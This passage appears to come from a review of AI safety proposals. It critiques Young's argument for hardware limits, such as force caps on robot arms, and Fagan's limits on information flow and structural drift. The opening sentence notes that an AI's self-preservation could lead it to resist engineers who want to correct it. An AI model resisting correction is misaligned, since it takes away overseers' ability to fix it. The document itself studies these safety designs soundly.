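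A tendency towards self-preservation could also make an AI safer, by keeping its safety rules intact, or more dangerous, by making it resist engineers who want to correct it. Fagan's approach to AI safety would strictly limit irreversible information flow, entropy production and drift in a system's internal structure. The limits on information flow and entropy are ceilings, like a limit on energy, and could restrict how much a system computes. A limit on drift could preserve a harmful structure as well as a safe one.

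### Young's case for physical limits

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues that the difficulty of specifying harm is a reason to rely less on specifications and more on hardware. The short paper describes ongoing research at Cambridge, gives two arguments about the limits of software, and proposes physical limits.

One argument concerns whether an AI can verify that it has understood its instructions. Instructions with 30 ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, have about a billion possible readings. Young proved that deciding whether any reading satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete in general, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Young concludes that a system that makes such judgements quickly must use shortcuts that leave some cases unverified.

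That is probably true of the hardest cases, but it is less of an obstacle to proof-based safety than it sounds. Tegmark and Omohundro already assume that solutions are hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted AI could search for a consistent reading, and a simple checker could verify it. Checking is harder when no consistent reading exists, because there may be no short proof of that.

Young's other argument uses information theory. Let O be the truth about whether an action is harmful and S the verdict of the specification (Young's symbol for it is I). If "harm" is an ambiguous concept that depends on context, then

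information that S gives about O < total uncertainty about O

so no specification captures the concept completely. Young proposes measuring the quality of a specification by dividing the left side by the right. If half of all actions are harmful and the specification judges 89 per cent of both kinds correctly, it provides about half a bit out of one, for a score of 0.5.

The standard theorem that Young cites allows the two sides to be equal. Young rules out equality by treating harm as external and ambiguous, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The score is also a poor measure of safety. A rule that forbids a drone from taking off gives no information about which flights would be harmful, so it scores zero, but it prevents every crash. A guarantee can be sound without capturing the concept of harm, as long as it errs only on the side of caution.

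Young's conclusion is still reasonable. Hardware should limit a robot's speed, force and reach whatever state its software is in, much as a circuit breaker cuts off excess current whatever the cause. If an arm's hardware could not push with more than 65 newtons, neither a forged instruction nor a mistaken idea of harm could make it push harder. Like the energy tank, this limit would hold for every decision the AI might make, but it would not prevent harm below the limit.

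This approach still needs a specification, because someone has to choose the figure of 65 newtons. But an inspector can measure force, unlike "harm" in general. Young presents physical limits as a complement to work on software and hopes to find out whether they can make the software's task easier. They can in at least one case, since an arm that always moves slowly enough doesn't need software to recognise which part of a person it might hit.

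The proposal is still a research agenda, without a device or an experiment. Young wants to work with robotics laboratories to find out which safety limits on existing robots someone could verify physically and which depend on software. The proposal is least useful for an AI that acts only by sending messages, because it has no physical movements to limit. Hardware could restrict which networks the AI reaches, but not what its permitted messages persuade people to do.
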